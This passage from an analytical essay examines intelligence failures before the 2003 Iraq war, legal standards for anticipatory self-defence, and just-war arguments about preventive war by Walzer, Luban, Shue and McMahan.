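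The commission's interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, since few analysts would admit that pressure had changed their views, and some might not know that it had. Jervis accepts that the political climate discouraged doubt and encouraged excessive certainty. He thinks pressure mattered most in the winter of 2002–03, when officials could see that war was coming and stopped examining new evidence carefully. When one official questioned the use of Curveball in Powell's speech, his superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". The expectation of war would also explain why nobody reassessed the Estimate when the inspectors found nothing.

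Politicians did distort the intelligence in public, by choosing the reports that suited them and leaving out doubts. Jervis argues that they had to do this because the agencies would not supply the message they wanted. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, argues that intelligence failures cannot be blamed for the decision to invade. Neither Bush nor Rice read the whole Estimate at the time, and the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it.

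### A low standard of proof

Jervis agrees that the intelligence failure did not cause the invasion. Bush later said that he would have gone to war even if he had known the truth about Saddam's programmes, because Saddam was a tyrant who wanted WMD and sanctions could at best slow him down. Politicians have reasons to say such things after a mistake. Jervis doubts that Bush could have known what he would have done, but thinks Bush's claim was essentially right. Honest agencies could have reported at most that they had no firm evidence of weapons. They could not have said that Saddam had given up his efforts or would not resume them later.

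The State Department's dissent is some evidence for this view. Its analysts said in the Estimate itself that the nuclear evidence was inadequate, but this made no visible difference to policy.

An invented example shows why the standard of proof mattered so much. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that Saddam, if he had WMD, would use them against the United States or give them to terrorists who would. If the agencies were 90 percent sure that he had them, the chance of an attack was 4.5 percent. If better analysis had made them only 60 percent sure, it was 3 percent. Anyone who treats a one percent chance as a certainty would go to war at either figure. But both figures are below the threshold of almost 9 percent from the pre-war forecast of deaths, so even the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons would not have justified the war by expected losses. Correcting the analysts' overconfidence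 therefore does not change the decision under either standard.

Jervis's later article on the Chilcot report supports this reading of the two leaders' motives. He writes that after 11 September both Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, tolerated less risk and paid more attention to unlikely disasters. Internal documents show that neither government expected Saddam to join forces with terrorists soon, but both feared he might eventually. In his view, they misled the public more about when the danger might arrive than about what it was, presenting a preventive war as a more urgent one.

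The American and British governments also gave Saddam little reason to cooperate. Jervis points out that neither tried to assure him that he could stay in power, or that sanctions would end, if he disarmed. Bush and Blair saw no need for such a promise because they thought he would never disarm. If Saddam expected an invasion whatever he did, he had little to gain by proving that he had no banned weapons.

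Even so, better intelligence might have prevented the war by changing other people's minds. Jervis doubts that Powell, many Democrats in Congress and many members of Blair's Labour Party would have supported the war if they had not believed Saddam's arsenal was growing. Bush could probably have invaded without their support, but it would have been harder. Jervis also thinks accurate intelligence might have influenced Bush himself if it had come before the attacks of 2001, and probably before he took office, when he had not yet decided that Saddam was strong and dangerous.

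## Does international law require less proof when the weapons are worse?

The US government defended the invasion of Iraq mainly as the enforcement of earlier Security Council resolutions. But on 23 October 2002, five months before the invasion, the Justice Department had also advised the White House that President Bush could lawfully attack Iraq in self-defence, even if the chance of an Iraqi attack was "relatively low". If that advice was correct, the law lets a government act on weaker evidence when it fears worse weapons.

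International lawyers disagree widely about this, as a hypothetical case shows. A hostile state has threatened its neighbour for years and refuses to admit inspectors. The neighbour's intelligence agencies think there is a 30 percent chance that the state has a hidden nuclear weapon, but there is no sign that it is preparing an attack. The neighbour's government asks its lawyers whether it may bomb the suspected site.

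### Leaving it to the Security Council

A lawyer who reads Article 51 strictly would say no, because no armed attack has occurred. *Jus ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation* (Joyner, 2009) quotes two standard authorities for this reading. One is a commentary on the UN Charter edited by Bruno Simma, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, which holds that self-defence is lawful only after the attacker has launched its attack. The other is Ian Brownlie, who asked "Why have treaty provisions at all?" and thought that Article 51 would have little purpose if it left a wider customary right untouched.

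Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American professor of international law, holds a slightly less strict view. She accepts that a state need not wait to be hit if an attack is already under way, and that a state that has been attacked may act to prevent further attacks if it can show they are coming. She therefore thought the United States and Britain acted lawfully in Afghanistan in October 2001, but she opposed proposals to invade Iraq, which had not attacked and was not visibly about to.

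In a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003, which Joyner quotes, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that the American argument for earlier action challenged the principles on which, "however imperfectly", peace had rested since 1945. He took the argument seriously enough to appoint a High-level Panel of sixteen former ministers, diplomats and officials to consider it. One member was Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser to Bush's father.

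In its December 2004 report, the Panel accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. In a passage that Joyner quotes, it concluded that states with "good arguments for preventive military action, with good evidence to support them" should take them to the Security Council when the danger is more distant. It saw no need to rewrite or reinterpret Article 51.

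The Panel gave two reasons. The first was that many governments believe someone threatens them, so if one state had a right to act on its own fears, all of them would. For example, Joyner reports that in 2003 India's foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, said India had "a much better case" for preemptive action against nuclear-armed Pakistan than the United States had in Iraq. The Panel's second reason was that if a threat is not imminent, there must still be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to return to the Council if they fail.

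The Panel thought the Council should act earlier than it had in the past, by force if necessary, and without waiting for an attack to be imminent. Before authorising force, it said, members should ask whether the threat was clear and serious, whether the real purpose was to stop it, whether other measures had any reasonable chance of working, whether the force was the minimum necessary, and whether it was likely to do more harm than doing nothing. The last question is close to the comparison of expected losses that Rice described in 2002. Members should also want credible evidence of both capability and specific intent. The Panel's main disagreement with the Bush administration was therefore about who should judge the evidence.

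The argument about time is weak when an attack may be years away but the chance to prevent it is about to disappear. Israel argued in 1981 that it had to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor before it was running, because bombing it later would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. The Security Council might also fail to act on good evidence, because any permanent member can veto a resolution to protect an ally. Defenders of the strict view accept that some real threats will therefore go unanswered, but they think this is better than letting almost two hundred governments decide for themselves when a rival has become too dangerous. The 2003 Iraq war supports their position, because the United States misjudged the threat despite having the world's largest intelligence budget.

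In the invented case, the neighbour is not allowed to bomb the site, even if the chance of a hidden weapon is 95 percent, because possessing a weapon is not an attack. The refusal to admit inspectors matters much more in the Security Council, which can order the state to let them in and impose sanctions if it does not. A 30 percent chance of a secret nuclear weapon is ample reason for an inspection, which does little harm if the suspicion is false.

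### The Justice Department's sliding scale

*Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (Bybee, 2002) argued that either earlier Security Council resolutions or self-defence would justify a war with Iraq. Jay Bybee signed the opinion in October 2002 as head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the president what the law permits. John Yoo, his deputy, soon defended a similar view of self-defence in law journals.

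Bybee began by arguing that Article 51 preserved the older customary right of anticipatory self-defence. He then pointed out that no treaty defines "imminent" precisely, and that lawyers should consider how probable an attack is and how much harm it would do as well as how soon it may come. Nuclear weapons had raised the possible harm, and missiles had shortened the time in which anyone could prevent it. From this he derived a test with four factors:

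- the probability of an attack;
- the likelihood that this probability will rise, so that the state has only a limited window in which to act;
- whether diplomacy is a practical alternative;
- the magnitude of the harm.

Bybee took from the Cuban missile crisis the central idea that a government may act on a lower probability of harm when the harm would be greater. President Kennedy had said that nuclear weapons were so destructive that any substantial increase in the chance of their use might count as a threat to peace. But Kennedy responded only with a quarantine, and Bybee acknowledged that a State Department lawyer had defended it without relying on self-defence. The crisis is good evidence that a government may take mild measures against a serious but uncertain danger, but it is little help in judging whether a government may bomb or invade a country.

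His other precedents were American strikes on Libya in 1986, Iraq in 1993, and Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, and the invasion of Panama in 1989. In each case the United States said it was responding to an attack on Americans that had already happened or, in 1993, to an Iraqi attempt to kill a former president. These earlier attacks were evidence of intent, which the United States lacked when it feared that Saddam might one day arm terrorists. Customary law also requires other states to accept a practice as lawful, but the United States and its allies had to veto Security Council resolutions condemning the operations in Libya and Panama.

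The 1998 strike in Sudan should have worried Bybee more than it did. He described the target as a facility "being used to produce materials for chemical weapons". It was a pharmaceutical factory, and by 1999 journalists had reported serious doubts about the evidence.

Bybee also relied on a 1997 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, about a dam on the Danube. Hungary had stopped building its part of the project because it feared environmental damage. The judges said that a distant peril might count as imminent once it was clear that the distance made it no less "certain and inevitable". Bybee inferred that imminence depends partly on probability. That is correct, but the judges accepted a distant danger only if it was certain, while Bybee wanted to accept one that was both distant and improbable. As he noted in a footnote, Hungary failed to prove an imminent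 peril because the dangers it feared were uncertain.

Another footnote cites a trade agreement between the United States and Jordan. The agreement allows certain protections against imports that threaten "serious injury" to an industry, but only if the threat is clearly imminent and based on facts rather than "allegation, conjecture or remote possibility". Bybee's test would have allowed the United States to invade Iraq on weaker evidence than the agreement requires for protecting an industry from imports.

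Bybee applied his test to Iraq without much of the evidence he needed. He argued that Bush could find a "high probability" that Saddam would use WMD again, because he had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and killed nearly 5,000 Kurds with nerve gas in 1988. These attacks showed that Saddam was willing to use such weapons, but only against victims who, unlike the United States, could not destroy his regime in return. Bybee admitted that he had no information about whether force was needed at any particular moment to avoid missing a window of opportunity. He still concluded that even a relatively low probability of an attack could justify war, given the "exceptionally high degree of harm", a limited window of opportunity and the likelihood that the threat would grow.

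Bybee's four-factor test resembles the expected-loss formula, but it leaves out the chance that force would fail and the harm it would do, including the number of people the war would kill. He did require a proportionate response, but he defined that as whatever was needed to remove the threat, and thought it might include removing Saddam from power.

Abraham Sofaer, a former legal adviser to the State Department, proposed a more careful version in 2003. He would consider the size of the threat, how likely it is to materialise if nobody acts, whether the government has exhausted the alternatives, and whether force would be consistent with the purposes of the UN Charter. Such a flexible test can still forbid a strike. Bybee quotes a 1989 lecture in which Sofaer, then still legal adviser, said there was no evidence before the Osirak raid that Iraq "had launched or was planning to launch an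 attack".

In the invented case, a lawyer using the sliding scale needs the probability of an attack, but the intelligence agencies have estimated only the probability that the hostile state has a weapon, which they put at 30 percent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the state would use a weapon if it had one. The chance of an attack is then 5 percent of 30 percent, or 1.5 percent. In the earlier worked example, force did less harm than waiting once the probability of an attack passed 2.5 percent, so on those figures the neighbour should hold back. If the chance of use is 10 percent, the chance of an attack is 3 percent, and the neighbour should strike. No analyst can reliably distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 10 percent chance by studying a dictator's speeches. Two honest lawyers could therefore give opposite advice, and a government that wanted a war could choose the advice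 to strike.

### The last window of opportunity

Michael Schmitt, an American professor, is best known for a different way of relaxing the requirement of imminence. He argues that an attack is imminent when waiting any longer would deprive the defender of its last chance to defend itself effectively. A later version, which he and other experts wrote for a manual on cyber warfare, also requires that the attacker be clearly committed to attacking. In *Preemptive Strategies in International Law*, Schmitt (2003) asked on what "quantum and quality of evidence" a state may act. He declined to say, without a thorough study of Iraq's weapons programmes, intentions and ties to terrorists, whether a war with Iraq would be lawful.

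The idea is much older. Bybee quotes Elihu Root, an American secretary of state in the early twentieth century, who wrote that a state may act before it is "too late to protect itself". Bybee also compares the idea to the criminal law of many American states, which lets a victim use force before the final moment if that is the only way to defend himself. Suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill her on Friday, and her only chance to overpower him is on Tuesday. Few people would make her wait. But she knows who means to kill her and when, so the example supports acting early, but not acting on weak evidence.

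Lawyers use the phrase "last window" to mean either the last chance to stop an enemy that has decided to attack or the last chance to stop a rival that may be about to acquire a weapon. John Norton Moore, an American law professor, told a Senate committee in 1981 that Israel's raid on Osirak would be lawful if Israel had no later opportunity, even if an Iraqi bomb was up to five years away. His claim fits the second meaning, since nobody could have shown in 1981 that Iraq had decided to use a bomb.

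If the law allowed a strike to stop a rival from getting a weapon, governments could use the exception very often. A weapons programme is almost always easiest to destroy before it has produced anything, so a fearful government can nearly always say that its best chance is now. Such claims are also often wrong. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor was not the last chance to stop Iraq's weapons programme, though Israel could not have known that. Iraq started a large secret programme to enrich uranium after the raid, and UN inspectors dismantled it in the 1990s.

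Under Schmitt's stricter version, the neighbour in the invented case may not bomb the hostile state, because nothing suggests that the state has decided to attack. If the neighbour learned that the state would move its suspected weapon into a deep bunker next week, a lawyer who followed Moore might allow the strike. But the move would affect only the timing, and there would still be a 70 percent chance that the state had no weapon.

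### What the International Court of Justice has required

None of these views says how convincing the evidence must be that the facts are as the government describes them. The obvious place to look for an answer is the International Court of Justice, which has several times had to decide whether a state that claimed self-defence had really suffered an attack. Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, finds that it has never stated its standard openly. The Court does follow a clear rule on the burden of proof, under which a state that relies on a fact must prove it. International courts have used four standards to decide whether it has done so:

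- Prima facie: some evidence points towards the claim.
- Preponderance: the claim is more likely true than not.
- Clear and convincing: the claim is substantially more likely true than not.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: the claim is virtually indisputable.

In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the United States argued that its operations against the Nicaraguan government, including support for the contra rebels, defended El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The judges rejected some of the evidence as "insufficient" without saying what would have been enough. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the United States had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf after a missile hit a tanker flying the American flag and a mine damaged an American warship. The Court held that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible. American divers had found other mines near the damaged ship, with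 serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines in the Gulf.

Three of the Court's judges complained that it had not said what standard of proof it was using. Thomas Buergenthal asked whether evidence had to be "convincing", "preponderant", "overwhelming" or beyond reasonable doubt to be sufficient. Green infers from the language of both judgments that the Court in practice required clear and convincing evidence. In Nicaragua, for instance, the judges wanted "some degree of certainty" and facts supported by "convincing evidence". But he thinks a 2005 judgment, on a dispute between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, contradicted this standard in several passages and applied it in others. His inference is plausible, but he acknowledges the risk of reading more into a judgment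 than the judges put there.

O'Connell wants the Court to adopt the clear and convincing standard openly. One of her precedents is a 1941 arbitration over a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged farmland in Washington State. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury before holding Canada responsible. It would be strange to require less of a government that wants to bomb another country. Green reaches the same conclusion because a state that claims self-defence decides for itself, at the time, whether the conditions exist. He thinks fewer governments would abuse the right if they knew what evidence they would later have to produce.

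The sliding scale conflicts with a principle that Judge Rosalyn Higgins stated in the Oil Platforms case, that "the graver the charge the more confidence there must be" in the evidence. Accusing a government of secretly preparing a nuclear attack is about as grave a charge as one can make, so by her principle it needs excellent evidence. Bybee thought the seriousness of the same attack allowed a government to act on less evidence. A government deciding whether to strike risks both making a false accusation, which Higgins's principle guards against, and failing to take a real attack seriously enough, which Bybee's test guards against. Neither rule is therefore complete without an estimate of how much harm each mistake would do.

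The Court's cases are also an imperfect guide to hidden weapons because they concern alleged past attacks. Investigators could examine fragments of a missile or the serial number on a mine. In the Nicaragua case, the judges expressly left open whether a state may act against an attack that has not yet happened. But in 2005 the Court said that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its strict limits, which gives little support to a government that wants to strike earlier.

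A standard of proof also does not settle how great a risk has to be to justify a first strike. A government might have clear and convincing evidence that its rival has a nuclear weapon but not know whether the rival will use it. A supporter of the sliding scale could accept O'Connell's standard for the existence of the weapon and argue that a small chance of its use is enough. Bush could not have made this argument about Iraq, because the evidence for Iraq's weapons would not have met O'Connell's standard.

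In the invented case, the neighbour fails at the first step because a 30 percent chance that the weapon exists does not meet even the preponderance standard. It would meet only the prima facie standard, which is too weak to justify killing people.

### Waxman's reasonable necessity

Matthew Waxman, a Columbia University law professor who had worked at the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council, tried to find a position between these extremes. In *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, Waxman (2009) asks how the law should deal with the fact that governments will rarely know whether a hostile state has WMD. He rejects both what he calls the traditional view, under which only the UN Security Council may authorise force unless there is a specific and imminent threat, and what he calls the unilateralist school, which claims a broader right of preemption.

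Waxman expects the uncertainty to last. He thinks that in the hardest crises reasonable people will disagree about the evidence, and that nobody will be able to settle the disagreement with a high degree of certainty. The journal's summary of his article, *The Use of Force Against States That Might Have Weapons*, contrasts his view with two simpler ones, which it attributes to Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister, and Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA.

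Waxman (2012), in *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence*, contrasts two American presentations to the Security Council. In 1962 Adlai Stevenson showed indisputable photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, while in 2003 Colin Powell presented a series of circumstantial clues about Iraq. Waxman expects future cases to look more like Powell's. He wrote that the main obstacles remained despite the reforms that followed Iraq and a new president, and he agreed with another analyst that it was especially hard to learn what Iran's leader would decide to do with his nuclear programme.

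There are good reasons to share his pessimism. Much of the equipment in a weapons programme also has civilian uses, and a government can hide a decision by telling only a few people. It may even want others to believe in weapons it does not have, as Saddam did. Better satellites would not have helped analysts much with these problems.

Waxman proposes a narrow exception, which he calls "reasonable necessity", to the need for Council authorisation. A government could use force if, judged objectively, it was reasonable to conclude that force was necessary. A president's sincere belief in the threat would not be enough. Other people would have to be able to examine the evidence and find that a reasonable government could have reached the same conclusion. The government would therefore have to explain how it drew its conclusions from the evidence, which Bush and Blair often avoided doing in public.

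Waxman says that a threat depends on intent as well as possession of the weapon, and that lawyers need to ask what the suspected state intends to do. A government that might launch a nuclear weapon poses a different problem from one that would keep one to protect itself while sponsoring terrorism.

The approach raises two questions that earlier lawyers had mostly neglected: how certain a government has to be, and what it may infer from incomplete evidence. Waxman argues that any answer involves a policy choice about which risks to accept and how best to discourage states from acquiring WMD. Deciding what to infer from a state's refusal to admit inspectors, for example, involves both considerations.

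A refusal is evidence of a weapon, but it is weaker evidence the more often innocent states also refuse. Suppose that the 30 percent estimate in the invented case was made before the refusal, and that a state with a hidden weapon would refuse nine times out of ten. If an innocent state would refuse three times out of ten, the chance of a weapon rises to about 56 percent. If an innocent state would refuse six times out of ten, out of pride or fear of spies, the chance rises only to about 39 percent. If the agencies had already included the refusal in their 30 percent estimate, the estimate should not change.

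A court might adopt a rule that refusing inspections counts heavily against the suspected state. This would make bluffing more dangerous and give innocent governments a good reason to admit inspectors. But the rule works only if an innocent state can expect to be left alone once inspectors have found nothing. Otherwise, its government may prefer to hide its conventional defences from an enemy that will probably bomb it anyway. Saddam had little reason to expect that Iraq would be left alone.

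The International Court of Justice considered a related problem in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had sunk or damaged two British destroyers. Britain could not investigate freely in Albania, so the judges allowed it to rely more on circumstantial evidence, and they inferred that Albania must have known about the mines. A state that controls access to the evidence may therefore have to accept that others will draw conclusions without it. But the judges also said that inferences from circumstantial evidence should leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

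A government that has already hidden one nuclear programme is more likely than most to be hiding another, and analysts should take this into account. But past conduct should determine only their first estimate of the risk. They should revise that estimate if new evidence contradicts it, as they should have done after the fruitless searches in Iraq.

Waxman also argues that his approach and the Security Council's procedures can strengthen each other. Inspections are one way this could happen. Inspectors sent by the Council produce evidence that every member can examine, and a state finds it harder to justify turning them away than turning away its enemy's officials. The possibility of lawful force outside the Council might also give a reluctant member some reason to support inspections. If a government did strike, the inspectors' record would help others judge whether it had acted reasonably.

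The most serious difficulty is that nobody with authority judges the evidence before a state attacks. In Iraq's case, Jervis thought the evidence that Saddam had weapons was good enough to win a civil suit, so a reasonable government might have accepted that he had them, and it would have been wrong. Waxman's test would still have counted against the war, because the evidence of Saddam's intent was weak and inspectors had found nothing by March 2003.

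Waxman's approach does not set a percentage that the neighbour must reach. A 30 percent chance of a weapon, without evidence of intent, would be a poor basis for a claim of necessity. Under his reasoning, the neighbour would first ask the Council for inspections. If the hostile state also turned away the Council's inspectors, and the neighbour then obtained good evidence that the state planned to attack, the neighbour's claim would be much harder to dismiss.

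### Which views did other governments accept?

Very few governments accepted the sliding scale as law. Britain was America's main ally in Iraq, but its attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, rejected the doctrine before the war began. He advised Tony Blair confidentially on 7 March 2003 that international law did not recognise a broad right to use force against a danger that might arise in the future. In 2004 he told Parliament that Britain accepted a right to act against an imminent attack but not against a more remote threat.

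At the 2005 UN World Summit, governments declared the Charter sufficient to deal with the full range of threats to peace, which was close to the Panel's conclusion. They did not adopt the Panel's five questions for authorising force. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, had also opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51. But many of its members read the article more strictly than the Panel did and rejected even the right to act against an imminent attack.

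Some governments were more open to preemption than these declarations suggest. Joyner finds statements by officials in Russia, Japan, India, Israel, Australia and Britain that leaned towards using force against WMD. Most were political statements rather than legal claims, and a minister who says his country might strike first has not necessarily agreed that its rivals may do so too. The United States repeated its claim in its 2006 security strategy.

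Governments were much more willing to cooperate on milder measures. About fifty states took part in the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led programme to stop and search ships suspected of carrying WMD materials, where a mistaken search would only delay a ship.

The last-window view gained more official support in 2016 and 2017, when the American, British and Australian governments each adopted some version of it, mainly to explain attacks on terrorist groups. Deeks had concluded in 2015 that state practice on the timing of self-defence was still changing, particularly for threats from terrorists and WMD.

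Joyner thinks that the spread of WMD has put the law on the use of force into crisis, and that states will not follow rules that seem to endanger their survival. He proposes turning these rules into legally nonbinding political norms that governments would use to persuade one another. He argues that such norms would influence states about as much as the present law does, and that violations would no longer damage respect for international law in general. Britain's experience suggests that he underestimates what binding law can do. Goldsmith had ruled out a preemptive war, so Blair's government had to argue from the Council's resolutions, and the head of the armed forces wanted a clear assurance that the war was lawful before his troops went in. Britain had to defend its decision on grounds that others could check, even though the law did not prevent the invasion.

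## Is it wrong to attack over a threat that may not exist?

Under the threshold formula, a government can be right to attack a country that turns out to have had no weapons, provided the danger looked likely enough beforehand. Many people find this hard to accept because those killed in such a war had threatened nobody. Their deaths count in the formula like any other harm, regardless of what they had done. The formula also applies to each attack separately, without accounting for what would happen if every government reasoned the same way. Philosophers have worked on both problems, mostly within just war theory, a tradition begun by Christian theologians about when a war is permissible and whom soldiers may kill.

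### Walzer's sufficient threat

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the best-known modern book in that tradition, Michael Walzer rejects preventive war but also thinks Webster's Caroline test makes a threatened state wait too long. He would allow a first strike at "the point of sufficient threat", a phrase he admits is vague. The phrase covers the three conditions Bunn quoted: intent to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk.

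Walzer does not count boastful speeches, insults or the ordinary weapons-building of an arms race as grounds for striking first, even if they frighten governments. He makes an exception for weapons-building that breaks a limit the two sides have agreed on, formally or tacitly. He also requires more than Vattel, who in the eighteenth century looked for growing power and past signs of greed and ambition. Walzer wants current, specific signs and actual preparation for war.

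Walzer's model case is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops, closed the Straits of Tiran and expelled the UN peacekeepers, and President Nasser had announced that if war came, its goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer still thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start a war, because Nasser would have considered it a great victory to keep the straits closed and his army on the border without fighting. Egypt's regular soldiers could stay there indefinitely, but Israel had to call up reservists and could not keep them in uniform for long. If Israel had accepted this standoff, Egypt could have attacked at any time.

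Walzer defends Israel's first strike even though Egypt probably would not have attacked, at least not soon. Israel was still in real danger, because Nasser had deliberately created the threat and foreign observers could see it. Walzer's test therefore depends less on predicting an attack than on what the adversary has already done.

The Strategy borrowed the phrase "a sufficient threat". Al-Qaeda easily met all three of Walzer's conditions for one, but most of the Strategy's definition of a rogue state concerns things that he sets aside. Hatred of the United States is only ill will, and a government's record of brutality and lawbreaking is the kind of past sign that satisfied Vattel. The pursuit of WMD comes closer to meeting Walzer's conditions. If Iraq had kept such weapons, in breach of the limits it accepted in 1991, that might have met his condition about preparation. But the American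 intelligence agencies' best guess was that Saddam was holding back from attacking the United States, so his intent was far from obvious. By early 2003 inspectors were also at work in Iraq, which makes it hard to argue that waiting greatly increased the risk.

A defender of the Strategy could reply that a careful enemy hides its intentions and preparations, so a test based on visible conduct protects the enemies that hide best. Walzer accepts some danger of this kind. He sees a great moral difference between killing soldiers who are already the instruments of an aggressive plan and killing soldiers who "may or may not represent a distant danger". But he also writes that there are threats "with which no nation can be expected to live". He had armies in mind. A hidden nuclear weapon in hostile hands might also be such a threat, but someone would still have to show that the weapon existed.

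### A permission for every government

John Yoo, who had been Jay Bybee's deputy at the Justice Department, and Robert Delahunty defended the Strategy at the start of the Obama administration. In *The "Bush Doctrine"*, they argue that the UN's rules are too restrictive and that even critics of the Iraq war should want preventive war to remain an option. Defenders of preventive war often argue that Britain and France might have prevented the Second World War if they had attacked Hitler's Germany in the mid-1930s, before it finished rearming.

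The philosopher and law professor David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), thinks that the governments which appeased Hitler had good reason to disbelieve his talk of peace. Hitler had praised aggression throughout his career and used violence at home, and by 1936 he had sent troops into the Rhineland. But the warning signs were harder to read then than they are now. Luban notes that even Winston Churchill was writing in 1937 that Hitler might yet prove to be one of history's great figures.

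Luban nevertheless rejects a general right to wage preventive war. He uses a form of rule consequentialism, judging a rule by what would happen if most people followed it most of the time. The threshold formula is for judging single acts, and the two methods can give different answers.

Suppose, in the earlier worked example, that a government is 5 percent sure of a threat. On average, an attack would save 10,000 more lives than it took, so by the formula the government should attack. Now suppose two other governments claim the same right. Each attacks over a threat that it thinks has a 5 percent chance of being real, when the chance is only 1 percent. On average, each of these wars takes 6,000 more lives than it saves. Together, the three wars take 2,000 more lives than they save, even though the first government judged the odds correctly.

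An advocate of the formula could add the harm done by the precedent to the cost of the first war. That is fair, but the harm from any one precedent may be small, since governments that want a war seldom need an example. Luban is asking about a permission that every government holds, and gives four reasons to expect too many wars under it:

- It would allow far more wars, including attacks by India and Pakistan on each other, and by the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.
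- These extra wars would depend on judgements about distant threats, where reasonable people disagree and frightened people reason badly. Even the leaders of the suspected state may not know what they will want in a few years.
- Each rival would become a danger to the other simply because the other might now attack it.
- Dishonest governments could exaggerate threats.

Luban gives least weight to dishonesty, since the other three problems would arise even if every government acted in good faith.

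The Oxford philosopher Henry Shue thinks that Luban underestimates the third problem. In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005), he develops an argument by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. Where governments rarely strike first, each is safer waiting and knows that its rival is also safer waiting, so neither has much reason to attack out of fear. If striking first becomes acceptable, each government has to worry that the other will attack out of fear of being attacked, and this worry gives it a reason to strike.

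Shue makes an exception for what he calls predatory terrorists, who will attack whatever anyone else does, so threatening them cannot make them more hostile. But he knew of no evidence that Saddam's government had been committed to attacking the United States regardless of what it did, or that Iran's or North Korea's was. A government that lists such states as possible targets gives them a reason to attack they may not have had before.

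One percent reasoning has a serious problem. An official who adds a doubtful case to the list of enemies "to be safe" may make the feared threat more likely. Vague criteria make this worse. In September 2003 John Bolton, then an undersecretary of state, defended the invasion of Iraq partly by arguing that Saddam had kept a "coterie" of nuclear scientists. But Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ people who could build a nuclear weapon.

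Luban does allow preventive war against a rogue state, which he defines by militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. He argues that an attack by such a state can be so likely that it is in effect imminent, even if it is not close in time. His illustrative threshold is a probability of 80 percent, far higher than the 2.5 percent in the worked example. Because the permission would apply to every government, it has to be narrow enough to remain acceptable even when some governments misjudge a threat.

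Luban also forbids adding up small risks over the years to justify a first strike. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one attack passes 80 percent in about 16 years; at 1 percent a year, it takes about 160. But a yearly chance of 10 percent probably means that the adversary does not now intend to attack, and that the risk comes from accidents or a change of mind. Luban wants any such figure to rest on evidence about the adversary's history, policies and likely intentions.

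Under Luban's exception, only the likely victim may attack. He considers Saddam's Iraq a clear example of a rogue state, but thinks it would have used new weapons against Iran or perhaps Israel, so the exception would not have covered an American invasion. This limit can seem arbitrary when a strong ally is better able to act than the victim, but it reduces the number of governments that could claim the right to attack. The United States could have claimed that right if it had confirmed evidence that Saddam was trying to get nuclear weapons and would give them to terrorists, but not if it only feared that his successors might do so one day.

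Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had already warned in August 2002 against making preventive war a universal principle available to every nation. Jeff McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* bases an argument about consistency on this warning. The Bush administration said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and had threatened the United States. Critics replied that the United States also had such weapons, had also fought such wars and was threatening Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Nobody in Washington thought this gave those countries the right to attack the United States. Iran has since adopted its own policy of preemption.

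In March 2003, Iraq had much better evidence for striking first than the United States did. American and British troops had gathered on Iraq's border, and their leaders had said they would attack if Saddam did not give way. An Iraqi strike on those troops would have come close to meeting even the traditional test of imminence.

One might reply that only a state facing an unjust attack may strike first, and that the threatened invasion was just. McMahan accepts the principle but doubts it would restrain anyone, because people in most countries believe the threats they face are unjust and the threats they make are just. He adds that the United States could not honestly claim that it has always been in the right, given its interventions in countries such as Chile and Guatemala.

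McMahan acknowledges that Luban has doubts about the argument from consistency, since the presumption that persons are equal does not obviously extend to states. A rule can treat governments differently for a relevant reason, such as a record of aggression. Such a rule would be consistent, but it would leave each government free to decide which of its enemies are rogues.

### What have the victims done?

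McMahan mainly asks what people must have done to make it fair to attack them. He first considers the view that the imminence of an attack matters only as evidence that it will happen. He points out that all defence is preventive, since nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. He imagines a patient who will be completely paralysed by an illness in about a week. An enemy plans to kill the patient then and has written the plan in a diary. The police do not believe the patient, who has nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks the patient may kill the enemy now, although no attack is imminent, because the evidence is so good.

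McMahan's next example shows that good evidence may not be enough. Doctors discover a combination of genes that gives its carriers a greater than 99 percent chance of becoming serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. A five-year-old boy with this combination torments animals and is fascinated by murderers, but has committed no crime. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to keep the boy away from other people for life. Doing so would still wrong him, much as a quarantine burdens someone who happens to carry a disease, and society would owe him compensation.

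Unlike the boy, the patient's enemy has done something that makes him liable to attack, meaning that using force against him does not wrong him. If the soldiers attacked in a preventive war are like the boy, the war wrongs them even when the prediction about their government is correct.

McMahan himself gives three replies to this objection:

- The target may already have committed an offence that makes a later attack more likely. If Iraq had kept WMD in breach of the 1991 ceasefire, that might have made it liable, even though the breach alone would not have justified a war.
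- The target may have begun to plan an attack, as the patient's enemy did. McMahan puts Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor roughly in this category and thinks there is a very strong case that it was legitimate.
- The target may simply have formed a firm intention to attack. McMahan thinks this can be enough, because someone who decides to kill you is already responsible for putting you in danger.

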